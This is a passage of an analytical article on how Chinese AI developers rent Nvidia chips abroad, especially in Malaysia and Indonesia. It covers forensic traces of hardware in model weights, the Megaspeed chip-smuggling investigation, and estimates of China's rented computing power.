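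The cluster would have the computing power of about 82,000 H100s. If all the chips were on one site and ran at 40% of their peak speed, ByteDance could use them to train a model with 10^26 operations in about five weeks. That is ten times as much computing as the large training run described at the start of this article.

ByteDance reportedly wanted the Malaysian cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from its customers worldwide. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It also runs more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola and the video creator Dreamina, and could use much of the cluster's computing time to serve their users. The reports do not link the cluster to a particular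 model.

Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, and it began leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in February 2025. At the time of the Journal's report, Aolani had about $100 million of hardware, which the new racks would have multiplied by 25. It was not clear who would pay for the new racks, though some initial payments had reportedly gone through.

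Aolani and Nvidia responded on the record, but neither confirmed the details. Aolani said it followed the export rules, wanted to serve several companies, and gave customers no ownership of the chips or claim to them. Nvidia said the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

In October 2026 Aolani said it had committed to about 80 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia that year, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). That would suit a cluster of 36,000 chips, at 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Aolani had also signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts, to start operating from the second half of 2027. It did not name the customers. A month after this announcement, Nvidia halted server shipments to the region, and it is unclear how many of the 500 racks had arrived by then.

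Nvidia's 49% cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business may have been another problem. If ByteDance took all the new racks, it would account for about 96% of Aolani's hardware by value. Aolani would therefore have needed other large customers, which may partly explain its expansion plans.

#### Smaller and more distant clusters

The best documentary evidence of a ByteDance rental concerns Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes filings by Nscale, a British neocloud that was preparing to list in the United States. Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's listing documents did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Readers may therefore not recognise a Chinese tenant even in a filing, unless they know the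 names of its subsidiaries.

ByteDance also uses an Nscale data centre in Iceland, and in early 2026 it was considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. It is not known whether the plan went ahead.

### Alibaba

Apart from Alibaba's use of Megaspeed, which the next section covers, the Financial Times report is the main evidence that the company trains models in Southeast Asia. Unlike ByteDance and Tencent, Alibaba has no widely reported contract in the region with a known price and number of chips. Alibaba still had large contracts with American cloud providers in early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), which doesn't give their size or location. The Financial Times reported in December that Alibaba had also discussed renting from Nscale, but no deal has emerged.

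Alibaba also provides cloud services to other companies from data centres in Malaysia. It has six there, three in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, according to an article by the German broadcaster DW on the Brazilian site iG. ServerNews reports four. DW wrongly describes Alibaba as TikTok's owner in the same article, so its count isn't fully reliable.

Some of Alibaba's expansion in the region has little to do with training models. At a conference in September 2026, its cloud executive Li Feifei announced new or larger facilities in Hong Kong and seven countries, including Malaysia, to provide local cloud and AI services, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push*. An Alibaba data centre in Johor is therefore not evidence that Qwen was trained there.

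Alibaba's most recent statement on training came on 19 November 2026, the day the US remote access rule took effect. Chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that the company was using chips from its subsidiary T-Head to train the next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). This is stronger evidence than an anonymous claim because Wu was speaking on the record and Alibaba would be liable for misleading investors. But Alibaba sells computing power from T-Head's chips and wants customers to trust them. Wu's statement also does not rule out that Alibaba is using Nvidia chips for part of the work.

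Wu added that more chip capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). That suggests Alibaba doesn't yet have as many of its own chips as it would like. It says it is training models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion weights, which would take a lot of computing power.

The statement is consistent with the Financial Times report, which came a year earlier and concerned earlier models. Alibaba may well have trained one generation of Qwen partly on rented Nvidia chips, then moved much of the work for the next generation to its own chips.

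### Tencent

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models, has signed several large overseas contracts, but its best-established rental is in Japan rather than Southeast Asia. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to Tan. The chips are near Osaka and together have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s.

The Japanese provider is Datasection. Its filing on the deal does not name the customer, and Tencent also rents from it in Australia, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). As with ByteDance in Norway, the documents show only that a large customer exists, so identifying it takes other evidence. These chips are outside Southeast Asia, so estimates for the region should leave them out.

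Tencent's largest contract was with Oracle. The Financial Times reported it on 30 September 2026, but Tencent had signed earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). The lease was to last five years and cover about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. It was worth an estimated $7 billion, with about 30% ($2.1 billion) due upfront.

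Neither company disclosed which chips these were. Oracle rents out AMD processors as well as Nvidia's, so some or all of the 100,000 chips may not be Nvidia's. The price is weak evidence of the chip type. Spread over five years of continuous use, $7 billion is $1.60 per chip per hour. SemiAnalysis estimated in August that an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour. The Oracle figure is 32% lower than that, although Infobae describes it as 43% lower.

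Even a price a third below an H100's would be low for Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast. Tencent may have received a large discount for committing to five years and paying in advance, or the contract may have included older or slower chips. The $7 billion figure is an estimate and could also be too low.

Oracle cancelled the contract within weeks of the deal becoming public. On 4 November the Financial Times reported that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, and that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had asked Tencent to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not verify the account, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). The reports do not mention any model that Tencent trained on these chips.

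Tencent also has a contract with Nscale for about 6,000 GB300 chips in an Indonesian data centre that should be finished in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, which cites a Financial Times report of 1 December. The Financial Times relied on internal documents as well as unnamed people, so these details are probably more reliable than those reported about the Oracle deal. Nscale's agreements with Chinese customers cover at least 30 megawatts and are worth about $3 billion in total.

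As of early December 2026, none of Tencent's major reported contracts was known to give it working chips in Southeast Asia. Oracle had cancelled, and Nscale's building wasn't ready. Tencent may have smaller, unreported rentals there.

The reports don't separate training from inference. Reuters linked the Oracle contract to Tencent's investment in "developing and deploying" language models, a phrase that covers both. According to Tencent's accounts, its capital investment in the second quarter of 2026 rose 176% from a year earlier, to 53 billion yuan ($7.9 billion), partly because it paid for computing power in advance.

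### What hardware did developers use?

Some developers publish the type of chip they used. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, says it also used H800s to train Kimi K2 and K2.5. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so both companies could have trained these models inside the country on legally obtained chips.

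Other developers have said they used no Nvidia chips. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, unveiled an image generator in January 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of chips designed specifically for AI.

A newer method uses the models' weights as evidence, so it only works on models whose weights are public. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

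Before training begins, a program fills the model with pseudo-random numbers, all determined by a single number called a seed. How the program distributes them across the weights depends on how many processor cores the chip has: 148 on a B200 or B300, 152 on a GB200 or GB300, and fewer on Hopper chips such as the H100. Training changes most weights beyond recognition but leaves a few almost unchanged. DePue generated the initial values for about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout and looked for combinations that matched those few weights.

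With so many attempts, some matches will occur by chance, and the best of these should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result is from what chance would normally produce). The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

| Developer | Earlier models | Latest models with readable traces |
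|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: Hopper | V4-Flash: B200 or B300; V4-Pro: GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 and K2.5: Hopper | Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro: GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7: Hopper | M3: B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash: Hopper | Ling-3.1-flash: GB200 or GB300 |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu | Not compared here | Hopper |

DePue also tested the match on real hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 failed to do so. By mid-November no outside group had repeated all the hardware tests, and the public code lacked data for two of the six models.

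The traces identify the chip that produced the first set of weights. A developer could start a model on one type of chip and train it on another, but would usually have little reason to. The traces don't show where the chip was or who owned it. Blackwell chips are banned from sale to China, so DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant must have rented them abroad or used chips that reached China illegally.

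The Hopper result is weak evidence of where Alibaba trained its models, because an H100 or H200 in Malaysia would leave the same trace as an H800 in China. It fits both the Financial Times report and ordinary domestic training. Tencent's result is a little more informative. Tencent had access to B200s near Osaka from about December 2025, but its newest model that DePue could read began training on Hopper chips. Tencent may have used the Osaka cluster for inference, other models or later stages of training.

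The same article estimates how many chips each model trained on Blackwell chips needed, based on the model's size, the amount of training data and a training run of two to three months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 2,000 to 2,500 chips and Kimi K3 about 2,000 to 3,000. These ranges are rough, but the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

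INF Tech's 2,304-chip cluster in Jakarta would therefore be about large enough for the final training run of a leading Chinese model, although developers need many more chips for earlier experiments. A rental of this size can matter even though it is smaller than ByteDance's, and it is much harder for outsiders to notice.

### DeepSeek's models up to V4

DeepSeek is the main exception to offshore training. The Financial Times's sources said it trained in China on Nvidia chips from before the bans. This agrees with the company's own disclosure that it used H800s for DeepSeek-V3 and for R1, the reasoning model it built from V3.

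The report that DeepSeek trained in China may still be right, but its older stock of Nvidia chips can't fully explain DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026. Both versions of V4 carry traces of Blackwell chips, which came out after the bans.

The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of data centres in Southeast Asia and shipped to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*.

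The traces in V4 make the report more believable because they support its most surprising claim, that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips at all. The estimated size of the training run also fits "thousands" of chips. But the traces would look the same if DeepSeek had rented a cluster in Malaysia or Indonesia. The case for training in China still depends on anonymous sources, though both the Financial Times and The Information pointed to China.

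DeepSeek has also worked with Huawei. Before V4's release, The Information reported that the model could run on Huawei's latest chips, and some commentators wondered whether DeepSeek had trained it on them too. Running a finished model on a chip is much easier than training it there, and the Blackwell traces make it very unlikely that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Huawei hardware.

In June 2026 a team led by Huawei said it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's own Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team started from weights that DeepSeek had published, so this shows that Huawei's chips can refine a very large model, but not that DeepSeek used them to create one. If The Information's account is right, Southeast Asia supplied the chips for V4, and the training happened in China.

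## What does the Megaspeed case show about renting and smuggling?

In The Information's account of DeepSeek, smugglers took chips from data centres where they were legal and shipped them to China. US investigators suspect something similar at Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud (a company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power). Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Alibaba was reportedly one of its main customers. Renting chips to Alibaba there was generally considered legal at the time, but shipping them to China without a licence would have been a crime. US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026, and it denies wrongdoing.

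### From a Chinese games company to Nvidia's largest customer in the region

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company partly owned by China's central government. In March 2023 it split from 7Road and took its present name. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, was its managing director until that November. Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, then became the owner, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both companies.

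Megaspeed's ownership matters because a Chinese-owned company would have needed a US licence to buy these chips, even for use in Malaysia. Nvidia looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it had no Chinese shareholders. But a human resources manager at its Singapore office told New York Times reporters that most of its directors lived in China and most of its clients were Chinese (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, 2025). C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If its real headquarters or parent was in China, the purchases were probably illegal.

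Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion in total, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, the server maker that also supplied the Jakarta cluster. One $25.4 million shipment contained H800s.

Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to calculate a larger total of at least $4.6 billion of hardware, with 136,000 chips, by November 2025. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator. The total works out to about $34,000 a chip, which is plausible for a mix of Hopper and Blackwell servers.

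Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). This total isn't comparable with Bloomberg's figure because it includes customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders. It also includes about $300 million of cloud contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The same hardware could therefore be counted several times, so the customs records are a better guide to what arrived.

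### Alibaba's deposits

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary formed in July 2023. On 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, which could claim it if Speedmatrix did not meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026, according to corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The H800 shipment is dated nine days after the pledge.

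Megaspeed's internal records list a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order, also involving Apex, for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an existing agreement under which customers would use chips in overseas data centres without buying them.

Each entry works out to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks, so these systems are probably also racks, and the "deposit" is close to the full price of the hardware. Alibaba may in effect have paid for the chips it was going to rent. Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex. Culper stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price, but the internal records support at least part of its claim.

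The records do not show who used the computing power, or whether anyone in China connected to it. The evidence on this comes from news reports and industry analysts. The Financial Times named Alibaba as a major customer of Megaspeed's cloud service, and *MegaSpeed*, a short review for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, calls Alibaba the primary customer. Nanos, Nishball and Patel could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test it. Megaspeed may have had nothing to offer the public because it leased whole clusters to one or two large tenants, or because many of its chips had gone elsewhere.

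Alibaba's payments also raise the possibility that Megaspeed broke US law even if it sent no chips to China. Most of the industry assumed that an ordinary rental did not count as exporting chips "for" a Chinese company. That assumption is weaker if the tenant paid for the chips in advance and could claim the equipment if the landlord defaulted.

### The evidence that chips went to China

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. That worried US officials, because some smugglers keep hardware in place for an inspection and then ship it on. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. The equipment could also have been waiting to be installed, since steady deliveries had begun only two or three months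 earlier and large clusters take time to set up.

Bloomberg later found a gap between the chips Megaspeed had imported and those it appeared to have in use. Bridge Data Centres, one of Megaspeed's landlords, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for it in Malaysia. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the figure implied by Tencent's Indonesian project, that would power about 34,000 chips, a quarter of the 136,000. The rest would have needed other buildings, and Megaspeed did use other sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, but there is no public count of the chips at each.

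The most detailed evidence comes from a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company there, offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a bank loan. Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said these machines were too big to smuggle. A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s.

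Several facts link this site to Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, in a partnership "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Alice Huang has ties to several of the project's investors. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors an artist's impression of the project as its largest data centre, without naming the country it was in.

In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs form described the goods as storage chassis but gave the product code for computing servers. The price of $264,108 a unit fits servers with Hopper chips. At that price the shipment contained about 42 servers, or about 330 chips if each server held eight. The available records do not name Megaspeed as the sender.

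The loan documents are strong evidence that banned Blackwell hardware reached Shanghai, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it there. Only a few hundred chips can be counted from the documents, less than 1% of Megaspeed's known imports. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It treats Megaspeed separately, as a case of unclear ownership.

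Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that week, and had found no diversion. But Nvidia had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong, and a visit can only show which chips are in a building that day. Nvidia also described the business as "a small commercial cloud", which is hard to reconcile with billions of dollars of imports. Four months before the October statement, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, but this became public only in November 2026. In 2025 it had told The New York Times only that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months.

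Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. On 12 November 2026 it announced that a US law firm would carry out a full census of its chips and check its compliance. If the lawyers matched serial numbers to import records, the census could show how many chips, if any, are missing.

### Investigations and blacklisting

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. Singapore began investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers in February 2025 (Kok and Latiff, *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom*). Singapore could probably bring such a case without proving that any chips had reached China, because the offence is the false declaration itself.

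In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describe as its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments published this account on 16 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the account does not identify any charges, the rules at issue or the items involved.

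Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers. She is now in China. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a post on the partisan American site RedState, cites two unnamed people who said Washington's cooperation was limited.

The "no sell" list may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. A trade database shows a high-performance Nvidia board reaching Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025. It isn't clear whether the list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, or whether the board came from a reseller's existing stock.

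On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List: its owner Swiftdata, the subsidiaries Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand), and Alibaba's Apex. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them, but it allowed 30 days for shipments already in transit, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

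BIS said it listed the seven entities because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. The listing therefore doesn't establish that any of them smuggled chips. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said the company had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

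McGuire doubted that the listing would work, because BIS had left out a footnote that normally extends such restrictions to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. BIS rejected this. It is probably right about advanced AI chips, because a separate US rule already covers them wherever they are made, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The omission could still matter for less advanced foreign-made equipment.

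The next day, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise all data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. In June 2025 the ministry had stressed its neutrality on other countries' unilateral sanctions. The notice is advice, not a ban, but it goes further than the US listing in one respect, because it covers the space and services that keep existing servers running.

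Bridge Data Centres has ended its contract with Megaspeed and given the 68.4 megawatts to another cloud provider, Zenplayer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

### The change of leadership at Nvidia

BIS listed Megaspeed two years after opening its inquiry. Some US officials suspect that Megaspeed's Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, but others disagree about the evidence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation groundless.

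Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the day BIS filed the listing. The board cited President Trump's support and assurances from senior officials that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. It had set up a committee on 17 November to oversee national security policy and export compliance, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

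The political pressure fell mainly on the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other departments had pushed for the listing while Commerce was in charge of drafting it. Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote access rule. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Congress was also preparing to attach several chip-control bills to its annual defence legislation. The scandal probably sped up the listing and the rule, though it produced no new proof of where Megaspeed's chips were.

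### Why renting and smuggling are hard to tell apart

A rented chip stays abroad, and its owner can end the lease, as Oracle did with Tencent. The US can also press the owner, its suppliers or the host government to cut the tenant off. The tenant would then lose its computing power but keep any models it had already trained. Once a chip is in China, neither the US nor Malaysia can switch it off. American controls can still make spare parts and replacements harder to get, but the chip may keep working for years.

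Renting and smuggling can start with the same purchase. A company outside China orders the servers, a manufacturer ships them to Malaysia, and customs officers record a lawful import. A real rental business gives the buyer a good reason to order tens of thousands of chips, and would also provide cover if the buyer wanted to smuggle some of them into China. Megaspeed's Chinese customers, little-known owners and money from Alibaba are consistent with either activity. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to know where each chip is months after delivery.

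An installed chip may still be moved. In the DeepSeek case, the smugglers waited until the servers had passed inspection before dismantling them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The same chip could therefore be rented out for a few months and then smuggled.

Renting and smuggling allegations can also involve the same customer. US officials suspect a Bangkok company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, with Alibaba as one of several final customers, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). The reports about Alibaba and Megaspeed mostly concern rentals, so they don't prove the smuggling allegation, and evidence of smuggling wouldn't prove the rentals.

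The distinction between renting and smuggling affects any estimate of China's computing power. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were as fast as a B200 and the rest as fast as an H100, they would have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, roughly 40 times that of INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, assigns them by owner and bases its figure for Nvidia sales to Chinese customers on Nvidia's reported revenue. By that method, chips that Megaspeed owns and Alibaba uses would not normally count as Chinese. An estimate of Chinese use has to add them, except for any already counted in a separate estimate of smuggled chips.

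Customs records show that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips by November 2025, but the number it was renting to Chinese companies at any one time could have been much lower. The records give a running total of imports and do not subtract chips that are later sold, moved or switched off. After Bridge ended its contract, for example, chips in its building could have moved to another data centre, gone into storage or left the country.

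## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

The best estimates suggest that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips outside China in 2026. Depending on the estimate, that was between a fifth and a little over a third of the AI computing power available to them. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so researchers have to add up the reported deals and guess at the rest. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked the four largest American providers, none would say.

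### ChinaTalk's count of chips

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to count, for ChinaTalk, every AI chip that Chinese companies owned or rented. His central estimates add up to the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s.

| Where the computing power comes from | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | China's share of worldwide A100 sales |
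| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | The amount of undetected smuggling |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | The real speed of Huawei's chips |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | The size of one cluster in Johor, and of unreported rentals |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

The rented share is 1,026,000 divided by 2,842,000, or 36%. If the other three figures are right, the share could be as low as 25% or as high as 50%, depending on where the true rented amount falls in its range.

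Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. About 1.5 million H20s provide almost half of the computing power bought legally. Zakaria's count leaves out graphics cards, so it may be too low. The research firm IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards delivered in China in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. That total probably includes many weaker products that Zakaria left out.

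The smuggling figure combines estimates for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, Zakaria used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, Zakaria's simulation gave 312,000 H100e. That estimate was 240,000 until news of a single criminal case, an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised it by 30%.

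Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling through 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of these are documented in indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch calls its median about a third of China's total computing power, but that total evidently excludes rented chips. Using Epoch's median in ChinaTalk's count lowers the rented share only from 36% to 34%.

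Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. ChinaTalk's figures count each of its Ascend 910C chips as 0.77 H100e. That seems high, because Epoch AI says that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the performance of an H100. If the 910C also counted as half an H100, the Chinese-made total would fall by about 170,000 H100e and the rented share would rise to 38%.

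The range for the total is wider than it needs to be because the four low ends and the four high ends are each simply added together. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is roughly 2.2 million to 4 million H100e.

### The simulation behind the rented figure

Zakaria calls the rented figure "the mother of all uncertainties" and estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Zakaria gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta got a narrow range because its number of chips is public. The cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance had the greatest effect on the result. Other ranges covered Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres in the United States, Europe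 and the rest of Asia, for which Zakaria relied on tender documents and other reports. The last input was a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

In each round, the program picks a value for every input, adds up the clusters and applies the multiplier. To use invented numbers, one round might pick 350,000 H100e for the Johor cluster, 300,000 for all the others and a multiplier of 1.5, which gives 975,000. The next might pick 500,000, 250,000 and 1.2, which gives 900,000. After many thousands of rounds, the median result becomes the estimate, and the spread of results gives the range.

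The method shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer, but it can't correct a wrong input. The forecast of 570,000 H100e for the Johor cluster by summer 2026 is more than half the median, and it traces back to a single firm, SemiAnalysis. The multiplier has even less evidence behind it, because no complete list of rentals exists from which to work out how many are missing.

Later evidence suggests that the April figure included clusters that were still under construction. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1.2 million H100e abroad. It also uses Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centres to show that sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If both numbers are right, Chinese companies were renting only about 500,000 H100e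 at the start of the year.

About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas sites and Bridge Data Centres' MY06. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam. A mistake about who uses one of the Johor sites could greatly change the regional total.

### An estimate from demand

A day after Zakaria's article, Nick Corvino published another estimate for ChinaTalk, which starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two did not compare numbers until both had finished.

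Corvino first estimated that chatbots, business software, video generators, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest part, about 50,000 H100e, is businesses' use of models inside their own software, which Corvino put at 40% of the American level. Inference chips are sometimes idle, for example at night, so Corvino assumed that they work at 55% of capacity. That implies about 431,000 H100e for inference.

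To estimate the computing power used for training, Corvino started with DeepSeek's disclosure that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Corvino added 50%, assuming that Chinese developers understate their computing power, and then estimated how many training runs, including failed ones, all Chinese developers carry out in a year. The total was 298 million H100e-hours. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so this training needs about 128,000 H100e.

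Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e, a fifth of the final figure. The rest comes from one more assumption:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 20% is Corvino's estimate of the share of China's chips in use at any given moment. The rest would be in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. Corvino based the estimate on conversations and on the range other people use. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

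Dividing 558,000 by 20% also counts idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between inference requests or training runs. If only 20% of all chips are working at any moment, the calculation should start from the working chips, which are 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's figure.

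The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is therefore weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure. Corvino's method also can't show what share of computing power is rented abroad, because a chatbot's workload is the same size wherever the chips are.

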